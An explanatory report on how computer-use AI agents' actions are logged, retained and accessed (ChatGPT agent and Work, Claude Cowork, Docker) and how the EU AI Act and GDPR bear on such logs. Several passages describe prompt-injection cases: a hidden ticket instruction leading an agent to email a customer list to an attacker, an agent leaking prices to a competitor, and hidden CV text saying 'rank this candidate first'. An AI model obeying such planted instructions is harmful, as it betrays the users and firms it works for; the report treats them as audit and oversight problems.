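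The replacement also affects what an investigator can learn. A black box over the text shows only that something is missing. With consistent labels, "account 1" on the bill and "account 2" on the payment form would suggest that the agent had paid the wrong company, without revealing either number. But by default, Yuan and Li's system keeps the real values only in memory and deletes them after the session, so nobody could look up account 2 later. The system also linked items to the wrong label 714 times in 6,000 artificial tests with several possible matches.

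Wang and colleagues tested a method in which a language model replaces each private detail with an invented one of the same type and length. Realistic substitutes like these are the most dangerous choice for a log, because an investigator who didn't know about the replacements could mistake an invented account number for the real one.

Keeping an encrypted original for selective release would make these errors reversible, but the household would again be storing the full picture.

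### Storing fewer pictures

If a recorder captures only the agent's own desktop, the aunt's email never enters the log, so no filter has to remove it. The email also can't be recovered from the log if it later turns out to matter. Private details on the payment page itself, such as the mother's address, would still need redaction.

A text event is another substitute for a screenshot. For the bill, it could record that the agent entered €84.00, named the electricity company as payee and clicked Pay. Text is easier to filter than screenshots. In Beaumont's tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught all the private details in 91.0% of short desktop texts, such as window titles, and a smaller model that can run locally did so in 80.9%. The comparison with screenshots is not quite fair, because a screenshot contains more items and the filter has to locate each one.

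The text should come from fixed fields rather than a model's summary. Beaumont gave models 25 multi-step tasks with private details on the screen, then asked for a brief summary or next step. GPT-5.5 repeated at least one of them in 36% of tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 in 64% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 80%.

Text cannot always replace a screenshot. The reviewers in the PixelLeak cases, for example, needed to see whether a page looked right. A household log could record every action as text and keep screenshots only of important steps, such as the completed payment form and the confirmation page. With two screenshots per session instead of forty, there would be 10 private items to redact instead of 200, and a filter that catches 98% of private items would catch all 10 in about 82% of sessions.

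## What ChatGPT agent and Claude Cowork keep, and who can read it

Most people who use an agent never set up a log of their own. The agent's developer decides whether to store screenshots, where and for how long, and on a work account the employer has some control too. OpenAI stored the records of its ChatGPT agent on its own servers. Anthropic at first kept the history of its agent, Claude Cowork, on the user's computer, but later in 2026 it began offering employers transcripts from its servers.

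### ChatGPT agent's screenshots

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025 and has since replaced it with ChatGPT Work. The agent used a virtual browser on OpenAI's computers, so it could have paid the household's electricity bill without seeing the mother's desktop. According to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent*, the agent's screenshots of that browser stayed in the conversation history, along with the chat and the browsing history, until the user deleted the chat. OpenAI then erased all of it within 90 days.

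The limit for ordinary chats was 30 days. The longer period dates from Operator, an earlier agent that OpenAI merged into ChatGPT agent. OpenAI wanted the extra time to review possible abuse, according to AIChief's *OpenAI's Operator Retains Deleted Data for Up to 90 Days*, which summarises a TechCrunch report.

If the son had used his own ChatGPT subscription to pay the bill, the record would have been in his account. His mother could not have opened it, although the money and the laptop were hers, and he could have deleted it at any time. The 90 days were a maximum, so she couldn't have counted on OpenAI still having a copy after two months.

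When a website required a password, the agent paused so that the user could take over the browser. ChatGPT took no screenshots until the user handed back control, which kept passwords out of the record but also left a gap in the evidence. If the son had typed the wrong amount while he was in control, an investigator might have seen the page before and after, but not the typing. The missing screenshots would have been the main sign that a person had made the mistake.

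A limited number of OpenAI staff and outside service providers could read the content, including screenshots. OpenAI says they could do so to investigate abuse or a security incident, answer a user's support request, handle legal matters or improve its models. It did not train on business customers' data by default. The help page says in one place that private users opt into training and in another that they opt out. The instructions for switching training off fit the opt-out description. OpenAI logged each time its staff opened a user's content, but the help page doesn't describe any way for users to see that log.

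On an Enterprise plan, an employer could use software to download its employees' conversations through OpenAI's Compliance API. The conversations did not include the agent's actions on the virtual computer, its requests to connected apps or its reasoning. If an employee asked the agent to pay a supplier €84, and it paid €840 and replied that the bill was settled, the employer would have received the request and the reply, neither of which showed the error. The employee's own chat history might have contained a screenshot of the amount, which the employer would not have received and the employee could delete.

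Atlas, OpenAI's web browser, gave employers even fewer records. In its guidance for business customers, OpenAI told them that Atlas sent no logs to the Compliance API and that they should not use it with regulated data.

### ChatGPT Work and the cloud browser

ChatGPT Work handles longer tasks, such as researching a subject or preparing a spreadsheet. On the web and on phones it runs in the cloud. In the desktop app it can also use local files and programs if the user allows it. Even when a task runs locally, OpenAI may store messages and task context in the cloud, according to its *ChatGPT Work and Codex*.

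For websites, Work has a cloud browser, which again runs on OpenAI's computers. When it launched in July 2026, it could open only public pages, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. OpenAI added sign-in at the end of August, as MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* reported. The user now enters a username and password in a form that sends them directly to the remote browser. OpenAI says that the model cannot see them and that ChatGPT does not store them.

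The browser keeps its cookies and stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the data. If the son signed in to the electricity company as his mother to pay one bill, the agent in his ChatGPT account might still have access to her account the following month. He can end that access in his settings, but his mother would have to change her password or find another way to end the session through the electricity company.

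ChatGPT asks for confirmation in the chat before a payment. This helps an investigator because the approval should appear in the same record as the request. That record would show that the son approved the €84 payment, but not that his mother did.

OpenAI gives no separate retention period for the cloud browser's screenshots, saying only that information from websites follows the user's data-control settings. *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* says OpenAI permanently deletes chats within 30 days after the user deletes them, unless the company has to keep them for security or legal reasons or has already separated them from the account and removed identifying details. Files that ChatGPT saves to the user's Library remain after the chat is deleted, so if the agent saved the electricity bill there, the son would have to delete it separately.

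### The New York Times order

In 2025, the exception for legal reasons came to cover all of ChatGPT's private users. The New York Times was suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and the court ordered OpenAI to keep chats that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) calls the demand an overreach and says the newspaper was speculating that the chats might contain something to support its case.

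The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and most companies that used OpenAI's models through its API, but not the Enterprise and Edu plans. When a private user deleted a chat, it disappeared from the account, but OpenAI kept a copy in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open.

OpenAI appealed, and in October 2025 it announced that its obligations under the order had ended on 26 September. It was still storing a limited set of data dating from April to September 2025 because the newspaper continued to demand it. OpenAI said it no longer had to keep conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK.

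Suppose the son had deleted the chat about the bill on 1 August 2025. Under the 90-day rule, OpenAI would have deleted the screenshots by 30 October at the latest. The order suspended that rule, presumably for ChatGPT agent's chats too, though OpenAI does not mention screenshots in its account. Because the household is in Europe, OpenAI would no longer have had to keep the chat by the October announcement. It might still have been storing a deleted chat from a family in the United States.

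The copy would have been of little use to the mother. OpenAI said it would use the preserved data only to meet legal obligations, so she could not have retrieved it through customer support.

The order suspended deletion, so a shorter retention period would not have protected anyone. It did not affect some companies, including those with a "zero data retention" agreement, under which OpenAI never stores the requests or replies. Similarly, an order to the witness could preserve only a hash of the household's private log, and anyone who wanted the log itself would have to seek it from the mother.

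### Cowork's first records

Claude Cowork is an agent for office work that can read and change files on a person's computer and use connected apps. In March 2026 it was still a research preview. Anthropic's *Use Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* explains that Cowork kept its conversation history on each user's computer, where administrators could not centrally manage or export it. Anthropic's usual retention rules did not apply to this history.

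Employees' activity in Cowork was missing from their organisation's audit logs, the Compliance API and Anthropic's data exports. Anthropic advised customers that needed an audit trail not to enable Cowork for regulated work. Cowork was nonetheless on by default, and an organisation could only turn it off for everyone.

An employee had some privacy under this arrangement, though an employer that administered the laptop could probably have opened the files. Relying on the files was risky for an investigator, because the employee could delete a session and the only copy could be lost with the laptop.

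Anthropic still offers a version of Claude Desktop that keeps conversations on the device, which companies use with models they obtain through another provider. For each chat or Cowork session, the app writes a file called audit.jsonl, which contains the full text of the user's requests, Claude's replies, and the inputs and results of its tools, including the text of any letter Claude reads. The file also contains any reasoning text the model returns. It records the user's decisions about permissions too, so it could show whether somebody approved a payment.

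Anthropic says that the app does not encrypt the file and that administrators of the computer can read it. No setting turns it off. It disappears when the user deletes the session, or after a period of inactivity that the company can set from 1 to 3,650 days.

Some of these files have a chain of keyed hashes. But the app stores the key beside the log, so a person who can edit an entry can probably recompute the hashes too. The app never checks the hashes, and they can't be used to detect entries missing from the end. These files are better suited to reconstructing an honest mistake than to settling a dispute with the person who controls the laptop. Anthropic tells companies that want to retain an audit trail to send events to their own server instead.

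### Transcripts with a verified name

By August 2026 Anthropic had extended the Compliance API to Cowork for customers on its Enterprise plan, as a beta. The employer can now download a transcript of each session from Anthropic's servers. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* sets out what the new records contain:

| | Included | Excluded or not mentioned |
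|---|---|---|
| Products | Cowork on desktop, web and mobile; Claude Code on the command line and in the desktop app | Claude Code on the web or through the Claude Platform; sessions on Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud's Vertex AI or Microsoft Foundry |
| Content | Prompts, replies, the content of web and connector tool calls, and the text of skills and documents Claude creates | Screenshots and individual clicks, neither of which Anthropic mentions |
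| Identity | Verified user ID and email address, organisation, session and message numbers, times | Whether the person or the agent clicked, which Anthropic also does not mention |

This record is much better than the one employers had for ChatGPT agent because it includes the tool calls. If Cowork sent a file to the wrong customer through a connected mail service, an investigator could read both the call and Cowork's reply describing it. The transcript may contain less when Cowork works by clicking through a desktop program.

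Suppose the son's employer gives him Cowork, and he asks it to move his Thursday meetings because he is taking his mother to a cancer clinic. In March, his request would have stayed in the history on his laptop, apart from the copy that Anthropic's model processed. Now the employer can retrieve it with his name attached. His mother has no account with the company and may never learn that it holds information about her health.

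Only the organisation's Primary Owner, its most senior account holder, can switch on the Compliance API. Ordinary administrators cannot see the settings page, according to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Compliance API integrations*. But the owner can then connect outside companies' software, which gives more people access to the transcripts. One of the listed products, from Above Security, uses Cowork sessions to investigate insider risk (threats from a company's own staff). Another, from Harmonic Security, breaks down AI use by team, department and location. Forcepoint's connector imports past activity as soon as the employer installs it, so employees' earlier conversations can be reviewed too.

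The Compliance API can now include emails that Claude drafts in Outlook and text from Word documents, as well as agents' sessions, through a beta for Microsoft 365. Microsoft's Agent 365 similarly lets employers see what staff ask other companies' agents to do.

Anthropic's ordinary audit log is narrower. It records events such as sign-ins and uploads, with the person's IP address and device number where available. An owner can export the past 180 days. Anthropic says the export leaves out the titles and content of chats, but its list of events includes the new name whenever someone renames a chat. An employee who renames a chat "Mum's biopsy" could therefore put that medical detail into the log.

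### What OpenTelemetry adds

A transcript is convenient for reading a whole session afterwards, but a company needs to receive events as they happen to notice a problem while the agent is working. Many agents can send these events in OpenTelemetry, an open format that programs use to report their activity. The company runs a server, called a collector, that receives the events and passes them to the company's security software.

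The *SIEM record format* of Manus, another agent, for example, distinguishes four kinds of event: a user's message, the agent's reply, a tool call and the tool's result. All events from the same turn share a request number. If the agent paid €840, an investigator could use that number to find the message that led to the payment, which a plain list of tool calls might not show.

In March, before Cowork's transcripts were available, administrators could already use OpenTelemetry to track usage, costs and tool activity, but Anthropic warned that this did not replace audit logging. Administrators can now use OpenTelemetry and the transcripts together. Where a company gets its models through another provider, Anthropic recommends using the OpenTelemetry event stream as the audit trail, because the only other record is the file on the laptop.

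Event streams can contain fewer private details than transcripts. *Codex CLI Governance APIs* (Vaughan, 2026) describes the equivalent stream from Codex, which omits prompt text unless the company chooses to include it. Companies also decide whether to capture content in the version of Claude Desktop that works with other providers. If content capture is off, the son's employer might learn that Cowork had changed three calendar entries at 9:40, but not why.

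The events sent to the employer still carry the user's identity and the name of their account on the computer, so the employer can follow an employee's actions by name. Anthropic receives only a random number that it cannot trace to a person, and people often don't sign in to Anthropic in that version of Claude Desktop.

### Why employers want central records

Companies normally collect logs in one place, which conflicts with keeping a history on each laptop. If customer data leaks, the security team wants to search every employee's activity together and know whom to call. Elastic, which makes software for searching logs, gives an example of a ChatGPT Enterprise sign-in record with the employee's email address, role, IP address, city and coordinates in central London. These details help establish whether someone else was using the employee's account, but they don't describe what an agent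 did.

Companies also want a record that the person it concerns cannot change. OpenAI describes its compliance logs as immutable and append-only, meaning customers can read them but not edit past entries. If an employee deletes a chat, the earlier log entries presumably remain. Employers can also delete conversations through the Compliance API, but not the records that OpenAI keeps internally for audit and security. OpenAI logs every request to the API, so there should be a record of who downloaded an employee's conversations.

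These records may also be needed in a lawsuit, where each side may have to find and hand over relevant documents. Companies use "eDiscovery" software to search for these documents, but with Cowork's original design, someone would have had to collect the history from every laptop. US rules also require financial firms to archive certain business communications. A Global Relay product that Anthropic lists copies Claude conversations into an archive for this purpose. OpenAI designed its compliance interface for regulated industries with logging and audit duties.

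A fixed retention period makes such searches predictable, but the periods differ widely:

| Record | How long it lasts |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent's screenshots | Until the user deleted the chat, then up to 90 days |
| A private user's ChatGPT chats | Until the user deletes them, then normally up to 30 days |
| ChatGPT Enterprise chats | Until deleted, or for a period of at least 90 days that the employer sets |
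| ChatGPT Enterprise compliance logs | 30 days at OpenAI; longer if the employer saves a copy |
| Claude Enterprise audit log | Exports cover the past 180 days |
| Cowork transcripts for employers | Anthropic's announcement gives no period |

The logs last 30 days, which is too short for many investigations, and they would have been gone by the time OpenAI reported the Medicare breach. OpenAI advises customers to download the logs continuously if they need them for longer, and the employer then decides how long to keep its copy.

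Collecting logs centrally does not help if they omit the events that would reveal an attack. Harmonic Security's *Securing ChatGPT Work* (2026) gives the example of an employee who asks Work to sort new support tickets and update the customer database. One ticket contains a hidden instruction to email the customer list to an attacker. Work exports the list and sends it, using the employee's own access. According to the report, OpenAI's compliance logs would not reveal the theft because they hold Work's prompts and replies but not its files, actions or tool calls. To detect it, the company would have to compare these logs with those from the database and the mail system.

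Harmonic Security sells monitoring software, so it has an interest in pointing out such gaps, and employers may now be able to see more than it describes. Elastic's list of OpenAI's log types includes requests to connected apps, the results returned, and tool calls by Codex. However, OpenAI's *Governance*, a guide for companies that use Codex, mentions only prompts, replies and details such as the user, time and model. Neither list mentions screenshots.

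### Docker's local and cloud records

Docker makes a product that confines agents on a developer's machine to isolated sandboxes. Companies using it set a policy on what the agents may reach and choose where the audit records go. Each time the policy allows or refuses a request, the product records who made it, what it was for and the decision. Docker says these records never contain prompts, the agent's output or the values it entered.

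The company can have the records written to the developer's disk, sent to Docker's cloud, or both. Docker keeps the cloud copy for 90 days, and it can be searched and exported. Docker never deletes the local files, so they remain until the company or the developer removes them. The local files aren't necessarily private, because the company can run its own program to collect them. By default, Docker closes each file after five minutes, 1,000 events or 50 MiB, whichever comes first, so that program could have a copy within minutes.

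If an agent in a sandbox paid the electricity bill, the record could show that the agent had permission to contact the electricity company's website. It would not contain the amount, so nobody could use it to check whether the agent had entered €84 or €840. But it could show an attempt to contact an unknown server without storing any of the employee's request, so it is useful to a company that mainly worries about stolen data.

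### A private subscriber and an employee

Who can read a request to ChatGPT depends on the account. On a private subscription, the son can delete the chat about his mother's clinic appointment, and no employer has an interface for downloading it. OpenAI's staff can still open it for limited purposes, and a court can order OpenAI not to delete it.

On an Enterprise account, his employer's administrators may access, share and remove what he writes, according to ConductAtlas' summary of OpenAI's terms, *Enterprise Administrator Content Access and Logging*. The terms make the employer responsible for obtaining any consent this requires. The employer can read even chats locked with a PIN. According to OpenAI, the PIN controls access within ChatGPT, but messages from locked chats still go into the compliance logs.

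His chats can also remain after he leaves his job. OpenAI's *Data retention when a member is removed from a workspace* says that they stay for as long as the employer's policy provides, which may be indefinitely. Under OpenAI's rules, any limit the employer sets must be at least 90 days. On the smaller Business plan, colleagues do not automatically see one another's chats, according to OpenAI's *Managing data sharing and privacy in ChatGPT Business*, but members cannot export their own data.

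The employee was better off than private users in one respect, because the 2025 preservation order did not apply to Enterprise accounts. An employer's deletion policy still took effect, while OpenAI kept the chats that private users deleted.

A central record can also clear an employee of blame. If Cowork reads a hidden instruction and sends confidential prices to a competitor, the transcript could show that the employee never asked for it. When the history was stored only on the laptop, the employer might have suspected the employee of editing it. But the employee needs the employer to produce the transcript, and Anthropic's announcement describes access for security and compliance teams but not for the employee. National law may limit what an employer can do with the record, but the software does not enforce those limits.

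The son may not be able to use a private account at work, since Harmonic Security advises companies to block personal ChatGPT accounts on the devices they manage. To keep the clinic appointment out of his employer's records, he would have to leave the reason out of his request or make the arrangements on his own computer.

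## The duty to log and the duty to minimise in European law

An employer in the European Union that collects an agent's logs has to follow both the AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The AI Act requires certain AI systems to produce logs, and the companies involved must keep them for at least six months. But the GDPR limits how much personal data an organisation may collect and how long it may keep it. Neither law requires the mother in the household example to log anything.

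### The AI Act's logging articles

The logging duties apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Under the official wording in the European Commission's *Article 12*, such a system "shall technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its lifetime. It must be able to record events relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially
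- helping its provider monitor it after it goes on the market
- helping its deployer monitor it in use

The provider is usually the developer, and the deployer is the person or organisation that uses the system in its work.

Article 12 lists required log fields for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. The Act has no such list for computer-use agents, so it does not specifically require screenshots, transcripts or a record of every click.

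Articles 19 and 26(6), which Spain's AI supervisory agency reprints in a guide for companies (AESIA, 2025), require providers and deployers to keep the automatically generated logs under their control. If a log exists only on a firm's laptop, the duty falls on the firm alone, but a developer that stores transcripts on its own servers also has a duty to keep them. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law, "in particular" data protection law, provides otherwise. OpenAI's compliance logs last 30 days, so an employer that relied on them would probably have to save its own copy.

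None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. They will now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

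According to the law firm Cooley, a type of system lawfully on the market before its deadline can stay there without new obligations until its design changes significantly. This exception may not last long for any agent, because developers update their agents often, though not every update is a significant design change.

### When a desktop agent is high-risk

The Act has no separate category for agents. As *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains, an agent's classification depends on its field of use, not its architecture. Annex III covers eight areas, including education, employment, law enforcement and essential services, and lists particular uses within each. The listed uses include analysing and filtering job applications but not booking a holiday.

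In May 2026 the Commission published draft guidance on which AI systems count as high-risk. It is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, the draft counts tools that score, rank or shortlist candidates as high-risk. *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* (Angene, 2026) adds that such tools can be high-risk even if a person makes the final decision.

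Systems are exempt if they only perform a narrow procedural or preparatory task, or improve work a person has already completed. An agent that renames CV files by surname might qualify, but one that ranks the candidates almost certainly would not, because the exemption excludes profiling (automatically evaluating someone's personal characteristics). Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), linked agents would count as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose, so splitting the work among several agents would not help them qualify.

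General-purpose agents are harder to classify because classification under the Act depends on the purpose the provider intended. Under the European Commission's draft, an agent that its provider presents as suitable for almost anything counts as high-risk unless the provider clearly excludes high-risk uses in all its materials. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising shows the agent sorting CVs.

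On that reading, a product could be high-risk even on the laptop of someone who only books holidays. That person would have no duty to keep logs, because the definition of a deployer, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, excludes anyone using AI for a personal, non-professional activity. But the developer would have to keep any logs under its control for six months, unless data protection law provided otherwise. A rule aimed at recruiters could therefore cause a family's records to be kept for longer. Developers can avoid this by consistently excluding high-risk uses.

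*Boiling the Frog* (2026), which presents a safety test for agents, assigns the provider's duties to the agent's developer when an employee uses the agent to filter job applications. That fits if the developer's materials allow the agent to be used for recruitment. If they properly exclude it, the Commission's draft suggests that the employer has these duties instead, because a company that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's obligations. A small firm could therefore acquire duties designed for a software company if it uses the agent for recruitment against the instructions.

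*Boiling the Frog* also suggests that the draft could make all general-purpose models high-risk. This reading is too broad, because the draft concerns systems with a high-risk purpose, and the Act has separate rules for the models inside them.

### Does Article 12 require tamper-evident logs?

The wording of Article 12 of the EU AI Act does not support the claim, made by some sellers of logging tools, that logs must be tamper-evident. *EU AI Act Article 12*, by The Bot Club, says the article requires "tamper-evident logging of every high-risk AI decision". But the article does not mention tampering, signatures or integrity, and it covers events relevant to its three purposes, which need not include every decision. Even the detailed list of what biometric systems must log has no field that would reveal a later change.

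Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* concedes the point about the wording but argues that a log has no value as evidence if someone could have altered it unnoticed. Its author is developing a tool that signs agents' actions. The argument has force, but "no value" is an exaggeration, because other records can support an ordinary log, as they did for the two companies' logs in the Hugging Face case. The author also expects any signed chain to satisfy Article 12 if the key is outside the agent's reach, but a signed log would still fail if it left out the relevant events.

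*Article 12 and the difference between a log and evidence*, a community post on the Commission's Futurium website, makes a better case by proposing a test of whether an outsider could trust the log without trusting the company that kept it. This is a good test for a dispute, but Article 12 does not include it.

Other provisions may partly protect logs from tampering. Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance. This could cover an outsider's attack on the log, but not a firm's edits to its own log. After a serious incident, Article 73 requires the provider to inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the cause. If the log contains personal data, the GDPR's security rules, which expressly mention integrity, also apply.

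AESIA's non-binding guide goes further than the Act. It lists integrity and authenticity among the principles of record-keeping and advises companies to protect logs against unauthorised changes, loss and destruction. It also recommends recording who opened a log, with what permission, from where and when. Under the guide, someone must authorise and document each deletion, and nobody may destroy records involved in legal proceedings without permission. A company could do all this with access controls and backups, and the guide does not call for hash chains.

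Two draft standards are meant to fill in the technical detail. One is CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), the European committee's version of an international draft. It lists checks for tampering among the steps that logging "can include", which in a standard means they are possible but not required. It does require the organisation, with the word "shall", to identify its own requirements for integrity and confidentiality. A provider could therefore decide that it needs a hash chain, or that restricting access is enough.

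The same draft treats screenshots as a possible form of log entry and allows data minimisation to limit what a log contains. Providers must choose which events to log according to risk and explain any limits they place on logging for privacy. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association, adds that user IDs should be logged only where privacy permits, and that any outside recipient of the logs must be able to guarantee secure storage and later deletion.

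The second draft, CEN's *prEN 18229-1*, ties logging directly to Article 12. It defines traceability as being able to reconstruct enough of the system's operation for an authority or provider to verify that the system stayed within its intended purpose. A log could meet this definition without showing whether the agent or the employee clicked "reject". Where harm is irreversible, the draft also requires logs to be kept until someone can identify the harm and its cause, which could take longer than six months.

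*Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that by June 2026 the international standard had reached its final draft and the European one had gone out for comment. CEN lists publication dates of 14 June 2027 for the international standard and 30 May 2027 for the European one, about six months before the first deadline. Once the EU formally cites such a standard, companies that follow it are presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the Act.

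### What the GDPR limits

The GDPR already applies to agents' logs, whether or not the agent is high-risk. It covers any information relating to an identifiable person, so one log entry can contain the personal data of the user, a job applicant and a referee.

| GDPR rule | What it requires | Consequence for an agent's log |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose limitation | Collect data for a stated purpose and do not reuse it incompatibly | A log kept to investigate errors is not freely available for rating staff |
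| Data minimisation | Process only what the purpose needs | A text entry is preferable where a screenshot adds nothing necessary |
| Storage limitation | Keep identifiable data no longer than necessary | Each kind of entry needs a deletion date or a rule for setting one |
| Security | Protect data against unauthorised access, loss and damage | The log needs access controls and usually encryption |
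| Access | Give people a copy of their data, normally within a month | The company must be able to find one person's entries |
| Erasure | Delete data on request in certain cases | It must be possible to remove an entry without ruining the rest |

The right of access can extend to the record of who opened a file. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled on a request by a customer and employee of the Finnish bank Pankki S to find out who had looked at his data. The court held that he was entitled to the dates and purposes of the searches, but not automatically to the names of the staff who made them, because they had rights too. A job applicant could similarly ask when and why a firm's agent processed their CV, but might not learn which employee was using the laptop.

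The exceptions in the two laws look circular. The AI Act's six-month minimum does not apply where data protection law provides otherwise, and the GDPR's right to erasure does not apply where EU law obliges a company to keep the data. According to the German data protection blog datenschutz notizen, a company can cite the six-month minimum to justify keeping logs, but must still weigh that justification against the sensitivity of the data.

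The most workable reading is probably that the GDPR determines which personal data should enter the log, and the AI Act sets the minimum time those entries must be kept. The choice of what to record therefore matters more than the deletion date. If a high-risk system automatically saves a screenshot at every step, those screenshots are arguably part of the log that the company must keep for six months. A company that wants to delete them after two weeks would have to rely on the data protection exception, so it would do better not to record them.

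Data protection authorities have started to address agents directly. In early 2026 the UK's Information Commissioner's Office published a report on them and Spain's data protection agency published guidance. Both treat an organisation as responsible for what its agents do with personal data. The Dutch authority warned against running OpenClaw on computers with sensitive data. Companies still need guidance on how the AI Act and the GDPR fit together. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national authorities, offered to develop it with the Commission's AI Office (EDPB, 2025).

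Regulation 2026/1744 changed the AI Act and the EU's rules on aviation and machinery, but it did not amend the GDPR. In November 2025, the Commission proposed a separate bill with changes to the GDPR, including a narrower definition of personal data. Companies can rely on such changes only if the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, adopt them.

### Private owners and developers

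The GDPR does not apply to a person's "purely personal or household activity". If a mother keeps a log of what her son's agent does on the family laptop, this exemption probably covers the log, even if it includes a screenshot of her sister's email. The sister could not then use the GDPR to demand a copy of the screenshot or have it deleted, though national privacy law might still protect her.

The Court of Justice refused to apply the exemption to a woman who published details about her colleagues on a public website, and to a man whose home security camera also filmed the street. If the mother's agent put the screenshot in a public GitHub repository, she could lose the exemption for that publication. She would also lose it if she used the log for a business run from the same laptop.

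The exemption for customers' household processing does not extend to companies that provide the means for it, according to the GDPR's introductory text. A developer that receives the screenshot with the aunt's email needs a legal basis for processing it and has to protect it. The aunt could ask the developer for her data, but the developer might be unable to find her in an account under someone else's name.

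A second rule protects the laptop itself. Under Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive, the source of Europe's cookie banners, anyone who stores information on a person's device or gains access to information already there needs the user's consent. The exceptions are storage or access that is needed only to transmit a communication or is strictly necessary for an online service the user has requested. The rule covers all information, personal or not.

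When the son asks an agent to pay the electricity bill, reading the payment page is strictly necessary for what he requested. The developer would need his consent to upload the saved log afterwards for product improvement, because the upload is not strictly necessary for paying the bill. According to EDPB guidelines adopted in 2024, processing on the device can also fall under the rule once software sends the result to someone else. A log that stays on the laptop therefore raises fewer problems than one the developer collects. The directive requires only the user's consent, so it gives the aunt no say.

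### Is a hash still personal data after erasure?

A company can delete a log entry's content and keep its hash, so that the rest of the log can still be verified. Whether the GDPR still applies to that hash depends on who could connect it to a person.

The closest official guidance concerns blockchains, where the same difficulty is most severe because data normally cannot be deleted. The EDPB adopted a first version of its *Guidelines on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* in April 2025 and a final version (EDPB, 2026) after a public consultation. Questions about erasure were among the main themes of the responses (EDPB, 2026).

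PPC Land's *European data watchdog issues blockchain processing guidelines* describes the 2025 version of the guidelines. If a blockchain has to hold personal data, they recommend measures such as encrypting the data or storing only salted or keyed hashes. They also warn that even perfect encryption "will be overtaken by time" if the blockchain lasts indefinitely. Storing encrypted log entries on a public blockchain would therefore be a poor choice, even if the company later destroyed the keys.

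In September 2025 the Court of Justice decided European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board, which bears on whether hashes are personal data. The Board, an EU body that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from a bank's shareholders and creditors and passed them to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names. The court held that such data is not always personal for everyone who holds it. It remained personal for the Board, which could match the codes to the names, but it might not be for a recipient with no reasonable means of doing so.

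Suppose a firm stores a hash of each CV. While it still has the CV, it can match the two, so the hash is personal data in the firm's hands. If it deletes the CV but used no salt, a recruitment agency with an identical file could still make the match. If the firm destroys both the CV and the only copy of the salt, nobody can make the match. There is a good argument that the hash is then anonymous, provided the rest of the entry does not identify the applicant, as "only applicant from Malta, rejected at 10:14" might.

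According to Slaughter and May's *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain*, the final guidelines miss the chance to explain when hashing or encryption amounts to anonymisation after the 2025 judgment. A firm that can delete the hash as well as the data has little reason to test the argument that the hash is anonymous. An outside witness's copy is less of a concern if it holds only a single hash covering the whole log, because that hash alone reveals nothing about any single applicant.

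### Sorting job applications on an employee's laptop

A hypothetical firm with 15 staff advertises for a bookkeeper and receives 120 applications by email. On 10 January 2028 the office manager asks a general-purpose agent on her work laptop to score them against four criteria and sort them into "interview", "maybe" and "reject". The firm sends rejections on 1 March.

This use is almost certainly high-risk, and the AI Act's logging rules will apply by then, unless the agent was on the market before December 2027 and has not changed significantly. Before starting, the firm should check that the developer permits use in recruitment, because the firm may become the provider if the developer does not. It also has to tell applicants that it is using AI to help select candidates.

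AESIA's guide includes a sample log for a similar system, which evaluates staff for promotion. It contains the user and time of each action, the candidates' profiles, their scores, the assessors' notes, the final decisions with reasons, and alerts about discriminatory patterns. That is a sound list of subjects, but the firm already has the CVs and does not need a second copy of each profile in the log. A leaner version could look like this:

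| Event | What the log records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the task | The manager's instruction, the four criteria, the agent's version and the time | Her other conversations with the agent |
| Opening an application | The applicant's number, the time and a salted hash of the file | The CV's text and the rest of the inbox |
| Scoring | The score for each criterion and the stated reason | The model's full reasoning text |
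| Errors and blocked actions | Unreadable files, failed attempts and suspected hidden instructions | Routine screenshots of the desktop |
| Human review | Who confirmed or changed each result, and when | The manager's mouse movements and other work |
| Use of the log | Who read, exported or deleted entries, when and why | Another copy of the entries |

The log would take up roughly a quarter of a megabyte, assuming about four entries per application and 524 bytes per entry, the average size of Shah and Kathrotia's records. If an applicant has hidden the words "rank this candidate first" in white text on a white page, an investigator can use the hash to confirm that the CV in the firm's files is the one the agent read, and then look for the hidden text there.

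The stated reasons need more care than the other fields. If the agent marks an applicant down because a gap in her CV suggests a pregnancy, a filter that removes health details would also remove the best evidence of discrimination. The firm should keep the reason as the agent gave it and restrict who can read it. To look for bias across all 120 applications, the firm might need data on ethnicity or health that it does not have. Regulation 2026/1744 lets deployers process such data to detect bias, but only exceptionally and where strictly necessary.

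The review entries also protect applicants. The GDPR generally gives people the right not to be subject to a significant decision made solely by automated means. If the manager confirmed 90 rejections in three minutes, an average of two seconds each, the firm would struggle to show that a person had made the decisions. But the entries also record how she works, so the firm should not use them to rate her performance.

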